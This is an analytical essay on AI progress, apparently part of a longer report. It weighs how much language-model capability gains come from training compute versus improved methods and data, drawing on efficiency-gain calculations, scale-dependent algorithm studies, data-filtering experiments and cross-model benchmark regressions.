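Developers found better training methods and gathered better data while they were adding compute, so a graph of capability against compute can't show how much of the improvement came from compute. If most of it came from better methods and data, adding more compute would improve capability less than the graph suggests.

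Researchers try to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and data by converting improvements in methods and data into an equivalent amount of compute. They measure these improvements as efficiency gains, as in the earlier comparison of methods A and B. The size of the gain depends on the amount of compute at which they measure it.

### How to calculate an efficiency gain

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3e25 FLOP and improved methods. The company extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods and calculates that they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 1e26 divided by 3e25, or about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

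The company could also try its 2026 methods on last year's budget of 1e25 FLOP. In the example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain is 2.5x. Both calculations are correct, but they give different gains because some of the new methods are scale-dependent improvements, which have a bigger advantage at 3e25 FLOP than at 1e25.

The same numbers can be used to separate the contributions of compute and methods. With 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would take ten times the compute used for the 2025 model, so the year's total progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

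| Order of counting | Factor from compute | Factor from methods | Compute's share of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then methods | 3 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Methods first, then compute | 4 | 2.5 | 60% |

In the second row, the new methods are counted first and make 1e25 FLOP worth 2.5e25. Tripling the compute then raises this to 1e26, which is four times as much. Because the factors multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms. The company did the same things in both rows, and neither order is more correct. A claim that compute accounts for half of progress, or for 60 percent, is therefore incomplete without the order in which compute and methods were counted.

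Davidson thinks this matters little for measurements taken every few months or every year, because compute doesn't grow much in between, but matters a great deal over longer periods. In another invented example, mixture-of-experts models improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and 4 at 1e25. If a company adopted them while its runs were small and measured the gain after scaling up a thousandfold, it would attribute to the discovery a gain that came mostly from the later compute. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's compute.

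### How fast methods and data improve

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. They tried dozens of statistical models, and a wide range of rates fitted the data, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists later estimates of 3-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, now guesses that the rate is about 10-fold when reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining are included. He puts an 80 percent chance on the true rate being between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reproduce results others have already achieved falls 16-fold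 to 60-fold a year.

The range is wide partly because outsiders know the training compute, score and release date of few models. A common method is to draw a line through the models that reached a certain score with less compute than any before them, and with so few points the line can imply an absurd rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

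The statistical models have a different weakness. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods. If so, the data can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might cut the estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten.

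Ho's range is wide enough that compute could be either the larger or the smaller cause of progress, even before considering the order of counting. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods and data are worth another tenfold a year, compute accounts for 41 percent of the yearly progress. Its share would be 70 percent if they were worth twofold, and 29 percent if they were worth fiftyfold. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli found that the rate of progress from methods and data was also the largest single source of uncertainty about whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed amount of compute.

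### The few improvements that grew with scale

The changes developers have visibly made seem too small to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI points out that their designs are not very different.

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT took a small modern transformer, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They tested activation functions (the formula that each unit applies to its input), the method of representing word order, normalization, learning-rate schedules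 and optimizers. Most of the swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. The researchers' separate results, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but they measured a factor of 7.9 when they made all the changes together. Amodei has said that leading companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. A company that multiplied such numbers together could badly overestimate its progress.

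These tests ran at about 1e15 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the gains grow with compute. They trained three series of models: modern transformers, "retro" transformers with four parts reverted to older versions, and LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each series they fitted the usual curve, in which the loss above a floor of 1.9 is proportional to 1 ÷ compute^α.

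| Series | α |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the changes between them reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Given these scaling exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

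Gundlach and colleagues identified a second improvement that depends on scale. Assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is right, they calculated how much compute a developer would waste by dividing it between model size and training data as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. The developer would waste very little at the small scales where Kaplan's team had worked, but the waste grows in larger runs.

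They then extended all of these results to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the others they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88 percent of it comes from the two scale-dependent changes. At 1e16 FLOP, the same eleven years of research give only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain over a decade, so someone limited to that scale would have gained more from cheaper chips than from all this research.

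The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because the final experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The claim that the two changes account for most of the gain is better supported, because it held in every version of this check.

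Other work supports this conclusion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) combined three improvements that help at any scale in a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.5. His team estimated from the published literature that the transformer alone improves efficiency by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case. They counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed factor of 2, while one later paper estimates a factor of 7 at 1e22 FLOP and another estimates a factor of 20 at 1e20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain grows with compute.

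On this evidence, ideas and compute are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The transformer was a modest improvement at 2012 levels of compute and an enormous one at 2023 levels. This supports the view that more compute produces more capable AI, since added compute made existing methods more valuable. It also explains how efficiency could seem to improve steadily for years without steady discoveries.

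The result is less favorable to the compute bet, because most of the reconstructed gain depends on two changes in eleven years, and only one of them was a new kind of network. Gundlach and colleagues show how easy this is to miss with the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The transformers' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend is projecting gains over a network nobody would use today, and those gains could continue for decades without anyone finding a better method than the current one.

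### How much the data improved

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, partly because a model's loss depends on the text it predicts, so losses on different datasets are hard to compare. They judged from other studies that better data contributed at most a factor of 3, and left it out of their total.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han got around the problem in September 2026 by comparing test scores. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one publicly documented model design, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained different combinations of design and dataset with up to 1e19 FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

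The separate gains from newer data and newer designs don't simply multiply, as was also true of the changes to the transformer. At 1e19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give about 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

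The most important limit on this result is the small scale of the training runs. Grok 4's training run used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han think that better designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow, and much design research went into removing these obstacles. Most of them don't arise in a run of 1e19 FLOP, so the factor of 3.7 leaves out much of what the designs were meant to do.

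Their figure for data may be too high for large models, which have room for nearly everything and so depend less on careful data selection than small models, which can't hold much. The tests also favoured some datasets over others. The Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English and knowing code or law did little to help answer them.

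In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge similarly suspects that Llama 2 would easily beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or recognising internet spam from different periods. Nobody tests for this, and he agrees that nobody should. But it means that part of the measured gain comes from no longer teaching models things that don't appear in the tests. Leaving out that material reduces the compute needed to get the abilities the tests measure, but a developer can only do it once.

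### Whether compute can replace good data

The advantage of careful data selection seems to shrink as compute increases. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the sample and each filtered version, going through the text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best results with enough compute.

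The larger models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had put in random order. Adding these documents made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better than without them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, and that a big enough model can use this.

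So the efficiency gain from filtering, unlike gains that grow with scale, shrinks as compute grows and eventually drops below 1. Extrapolating from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a 240-trillion-token archive would give better results unfiltered from about 1e30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Below that scale, developers have good reason to filter. The experiments study the case where text is scarce and the model has to reuse it, which puts filtering at a disadvantage because it discards text.

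Developers can also use compute to produce data, because a large model's outputs can serve as training text for a small one. DistilBERT, an early example of such distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with only 3 percent of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold efficiency gain if, as is usual, the compute used to train the large model isn't counted. The usual count also leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for other models to learn from. Some apparent progress in data therefore comes from compute that a developer used earlier and recorded elsewhere.

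Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. If nobody has trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, copying the best existing model reproduces its abilities with less compute but doesn't produce new ones. Gains from collecting or choosing text don't have this limit. Patel and Han measured these gains, since they did not study synthetic data.

Their result is the best argument that critics of the compute bet have. The companies that could afford the largest training runs could also afford the best data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A plot of capability against training compute therefore includes the effect of that data. Compute would still predict capability well as long as spending on compute and data rises together,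 but not if a company bought ten times as many chips and trained on the same text and tasks as before.

### The compute behind the ideas

Compute and ideas are also hard to separate because finding good ideas takes compute. Final training runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, the rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

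Companies need so many trials because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small tests can also make a useful idea look unimportant. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that weren't short of memory, so it seemed to offer little. It later became important in models such as Falcon and PaLM. According to Epoch AI, reasoning at length would probably also have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2.

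Like method B in the earlier example, an improvement that grows with scale is easier to notice in larger experiments. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly implemented transformer would then beat an LSTM, because the poor implementation might reduce its efficiency gain from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100, which would still be impossible to miss. On a small computer in 2012, an equally poor implementation could have hidden the advantage completely. If improvements usually behave like this, growth in compute makes it more likely that somebody finds the next method, as the compute bet assumes.

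Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the largest runs are now so big that the world can run only a few of them. Josephson answers that "small" experiments have grown too, and that one at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than it could have used a few years ago. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle the matter, because experiments, budgets and the number of researchers have all grown together, and there has been no period when researchers kept working while their compute stayed the same.

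DeepSeek comes closest to a test of whether a laboratory can make progress with limited compute. American export controls limited its access to chips, and the final run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, more efficient handling of memory, and less precise arithmetic. So a shortage of compute didn't prevent good research, and may even have encouraged it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that laboratories with less compute have a reason to take risks on ideas that would save a lot of it. But Josephson notes that the ideas that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and a company behind the leaders can learn from what the leaders have already tested.

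If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found only weak evidence of it. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about OpenAI's level when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's.

### If compute had stopped growing

Anyone betting on compute needs to know how much slower progress would have been with less of it, but doesn't need a percentage split. Some evidence suggests that progress could have continued for a while with less compute. Ho wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent improvements do. Better data could therefore sustain progress while training runs stop growing. Total compute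 may have kept growing, though. OpenAI says its total compute roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, again about three times the previous year's amount. More of that compute could go to experiments, reinforcement learning and producing data while the final runs stayed the same size.

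A pause in compute growth would slow progress by more than the lost compute alone. Suppose the company in Davidson's example had discovered the same methods in 2026 but had stayed at 1e25 FLOP. Its new model would have been worth 2.5 times the compute of the old one, instead of 10 times. The company would have given up a threefold increase in compute but lost a factor of 4, because its new methods would also have helped less at the smaller scale. With less compute for experiments, it might not have found all of those methods either. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow, but assumes efficiency gains will continue at their past rate, will probably predict too much progress.

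## Compute and test scores compared across many models

Researchers can also judge what compute contributes by estimating how much compute each of many existing systems used and checking how closely performance follows it. These comparisons cover full-sized systems and decades of changing methods, which small controlled experiments can't do. But the systems also differ in many other ways, and most of those differences grew along with compute.

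### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a straight line relating systems' performance to the logarithm of their compute in each of five fields. The R² of each line is the share of the variation in performance that compute accounts for. It would be 100 percent if every system lay exactly on the line, and zero if compute didn't help predict performance.

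| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

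Elo is a rating scale on which a player rated 242 points above an opponent wins about 80 percent of the available game points. The results in the last two rows are weaker than they look. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to work out the compute. For drilling, the 85 percent applies only to the variation that remained after Thompson and colleagues removed the trend over time. They removed it because oil gets harder to find as companies use up the easy sites.

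Go is the best test of whether the link between compute and performance holds when techniques change, because Go programs went through two big changes. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, and about a decade later DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. A single line fitted to the programs since 1990 still shows a clear rise in performance with compute. But it accounts for only half of the variation, far less than in chess, where most programs used the same kind of search throughout. Thompson and colleagues didn't fit separate lines before and after each change, so their result can't show how much a new technique raised performance at the same compute.

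Thompson and colleagues interpret the chess figure to mean that everything other than compute, including better algorithms, explains only 12 percent of the variation. But that figure can't measure the contribution of better algorithms. They also cite a test which found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Better programs could therefore have replaced an enormous amount of compute. Compute explains most of the variation statistically because better programs and faster machines arrived together.

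In protein folding, giving a single system, Rosetta@home, ten times the compute raised its score on the hardest problems by at most 3 points out of 100. Across different systems, ten times the compute was associated with a rise of 6.7 points. The systems with more compute probably also had better methods. The larger figure is reasonable for forecasting progress across the whole field if methods keep improving as compute grows, but a developer who only buys more chips should expect the smaller gain.

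Two things that both rise over time will appear related even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues tested whether bigger jumps in compute from one data point to the next came with bigger jumps in performance. R² fell to 24 percent in Go, 18 percent in drilling and 3 percent in chess. In weather forecasting, it was 37 percent for forecasts three days ahead, and longer forecasts showed no significant relation. This is a harsh test, since people may need years to make full use of new hardware. For evidence that compute causes improvement, Thompson and colleagues rely more on experiments by engineers in these fields. The American weather service, for example, runs a calculation for longer than it normally could to see what it would gain from a faster computer. Such experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't confirm the percentages in the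 table.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Chess programs have played on the same rating scale for decades. Language models have no equivalent, because benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, and then can't distinguish good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

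expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has an α of 0.21, so raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 points of capability. WeirdML, a programming test, has an α of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

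A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This makes it possible to compare a model that took only an easy test with one that took only a hard test, if enough other models took both. Those models' scores show how much harder the second test is. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

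This calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so any relation between them and capability isn't built into the scores. Ho and colleagues applied an early version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Capability rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and also with time. Compute grew by a fairly steady factor each year, so a straight-line relation with one would tend to produce a straight-line relation with the other. To separate compute from everything else that changed over those years, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, that is about 0.8 units for each tenfold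 increase, twice the gain within a family. Plotting the leading models against compute would therefore overstate the effect of compute alone.

By this calculation, growth in compute accounted for about half of the yearly improvement, but the estimate is based on only three families of four models each. The gain from ten times the compute ranged from 0.28 units in the Llama 3.1 family to 0.46 in the Llama 2 family, so compute's share could be from about a third to three fifths.

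A single capability score also leaves out differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better at programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that uses images. But the part of ability that depends on compute may be fairly simple. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in scores on six benchmarks, and that only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute.

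### When reasoning models arrived

The highest ECI score has risen faster since developers turned to RL and long reasoning. Its growth should have slowed if the old methods had been running out and nothing had replaced them. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. One of the models released that month, o1-mini, scores about 137. Two years later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which fits the pace of 14 points a year.

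There is good evidence that progress has sped up, though exactly when this began is uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to results from the models known at various dates and tested how well each predicted the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on that kind of situation.

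So the change of method brought faster progress, at least in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answers. A forecaster who extended the ECI trend in September 2024 would have correctly predicted continued progress but slightly underestimated it. This is some evidence for the compute bet, but it doesn't show that compute drove the faster trend, because outsiders rarely know how much compute went into these models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots benchmark scores against compute, but it omits many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. As a result, there is little data relating capability to compute after the change of method.

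### The best score for a given budget

Zhang and colleagues estimated their capability boundary for six benchmarks. The boundary is the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 models, most of them on a public leaderboard for models that anyone can download. The boundary forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 1e24 FLOP, it is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions) and 54 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH collection.

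Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary moves as methods change. They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a boundary to each period, and counted how many models in the next one exceeded it. If the boundary had not moved, about 2 percent should have exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a test of graduate-level science, the share was within two percentage points of that. The later periods lasted only three months each, so the boundary had less time to move. But Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, some from as late as March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly still lay above the best of them.

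Mathematics was the main exception. The boundary there kept rising, so predictions from an old curve of what a pretraining budget could achieve would have been too low. Mathematics is also where developers changed their training methods most. Models that have only been pretrained score far below the boundary on mathematics, which leaves plenty of room for RL and longer reasoning to improve them, whereas on MMLU-Pro they already score close to it and later training can add little.

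The best score attainable with a given amount of *pretraining* compute therefore rose with the new methods. This fits the claim that more compute keeps producing more capable AI but can't confirm it, because part of the rise may come from better methods and part from RL and inference compute, which the boundary doesn't include.

The new mathematics boundary rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, and hardly at all for those with little. This agrees with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which better-pretrained models gained more from RL. If the pattern is general, new training methods add to the gains from earlier compute instead of replacing them.

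### How much of the difference between models is compute

Perhaps the leading companies are ahead because of techniques they keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted one equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting them so that random guessing counts as zero:

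log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. With a slope of 0.79, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 30 percent to 49 percent, and another tenfold increase raises it to 68 percent. The period effect covers progress that all developers share, and the company effect covers a single developer's lasting advantages, or its "secret sauce".

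Because compute's share depends on the order in which the factors are counted, as in Davidson's example, Mertens and colleagues averaged over every possible order. On average, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation among all 809 models, company effects for 14 percent, and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is differences between individual models that the equation doesn't explain. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share is 45 percent.

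These seemingly low shares describe differences between any two models. A single company's models can differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. Even after allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance, because their compute grew so much.

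This figure comes from comparing the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or 2.5 in log-odds. In the equation, compute adds 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the companies 0.3, while 1.3 is subtracted because GPT-4.5 scored lower than predicted from its compute.

The result depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Mertens and colleagues assume it used about 4e27 FLOP, based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times the 5e26 FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 instead used 5e26 FLOP, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2, and much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

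Compute's estimated contribution also depends on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation separately to the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope was only 0.47. With that slope, compute contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 using their figure for GPT-4.5, and 1.3 using the lower figure. On these numbers, compute supplied at least half of the improvement at the frontier, and perhaps nearly all of it. The slope of 0.47 may be too low, because errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten a fitted line. When Mertens and colleagues left out every model that depended on LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, compute remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier, though this removed the largest closed models from the frontier.

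Nearly all the shared progress in their results came by the first half of 2024, when efficiency was roughly 7.5 times its level in the first period. It was about the same in early 2025. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the boundary for MMLU-Pro has hardly moved since mid-2024. But both studies draw mainly on the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

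Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Their main results therefore cover only pretraining and the lighter training that followed it, and can't show whether compute mattered as much after the shift to reasoning models. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

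### Small models that outscore large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, draws a very different conclusion from the same leaderboard. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outscores Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outscores BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker plots two years of leaderboard submissions to show that these cases are part of a systematic trend. Hooker adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

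The examples compare parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8e24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2e23. Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon with roughly a fifth of the compute, which is impressive, but much less so than the difference in parameters suggests.

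The models also came out at different times, Falcon 180B in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress between those two periods was worth nearly an eightfold increase in compute. Their equation, in which compute is the largest single influence, therefore predicts that a typical 2024 model would match a 2023 model trained with five times as much compute, so Hooker's best-known example should not surprise even someone who believes that compute drives progress.

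Models can need less compute to reach a given score even while more compute still produces more capable models. Methods can improve so that this year's small model matches last year's large one, while this year's large model is better than both. The evidence would count against a link between compute and capability only if large models stopped beating small ones of the same date built with equally good methods.

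Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach early and late in their data. It rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hard MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Small models improved enormously, as Hooker says, but the advantage of larger models, measured in log-odds, also grew on both tests. On the MATH problems, small models now come so close to the maximum that larger ones can't score much higher. Larger models remain clearly ahead on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge and where scores still have room to rise.

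The drop in compute needed to reach a given score can also look larger than it is. Among major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold drop in the compute needed for an adjusted score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. The comparison ends with a small model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5e21 FLOP. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining it briefly, and that figure is too low to include the compute used to train the larger model.

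Hooker's argument is stronger for individual models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examines whether passing a certain amount of training compute changes how risky a model is, as rules based on compute thresholds assume. Efficiency can differ 41-fold within a single company, so training compute is a poor guide to what any one model can do. It is a much better guide to how the best models will compare with the best of a few years earlier, which is the comparison the compute bet depends on.

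### What grew along with compute

All these studies share a problem that more observations of the same kind won't solve. The companies with the most compute could also afford the best training data and the most experienced researchers. The period effects in Mertens and colleagues' equation remove improvements that reached everyone, and the company effects remove advantages that a developer kept throughout. Neither removes advantages that a company reserves for its biggest projects. If a company gives its largest model its best data and strongest team, the estimated effect of compute includes their contribution. Companies also tend to give large budgets to recipes that have already done well in small trials, which also makes compute look more effective than it is.

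The number of models can also give a false sense of precision. Many entries on the public leaderboard are versions of the same pretrained network that different people have trained a little further. Mertens and colleagues could trace 770 of the leaderboard's models to 211 base models, so thousands of scores may provide only a few hundred independent tests of what pretraining compute can do. The choice of models matters too. Capability is strongly correlated with both compute and release date, and Epoch AI warns that a correlation changes with the range of models included.

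Benchmarks are another source of error because developers can train towards the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who release their models for download do this more aggressively. That would make small open models look closer to the frontier than they are and exaggerate Hooker's trend.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing 90 models' scores on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 came out in February 2025, so only models released after that could have trained on its questions. Those models did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). MATH-500 was older than every model in the comparison, so if its questions had leaked, its scores would also have been inflated and the check could have missed a leak of AIME questions.

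## What the leading laboratories' own training runs show

Outsiders who compare models usually see only the finished products and have to guess how much compute went into the best ones. For years they judged the leading companies' largest training runs this way, and some products were disappointing enough that people declared scaling over. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own records of pretraining loss, and Anthropic disclosed roughly how much compute most of its recent models had taken. The loss records weaken the case that the earlier disappointments marked the end of pretraining. The compute figure fits poorly with the view that capability follows the size of training runs.

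### Runs that looked like failures of scaling

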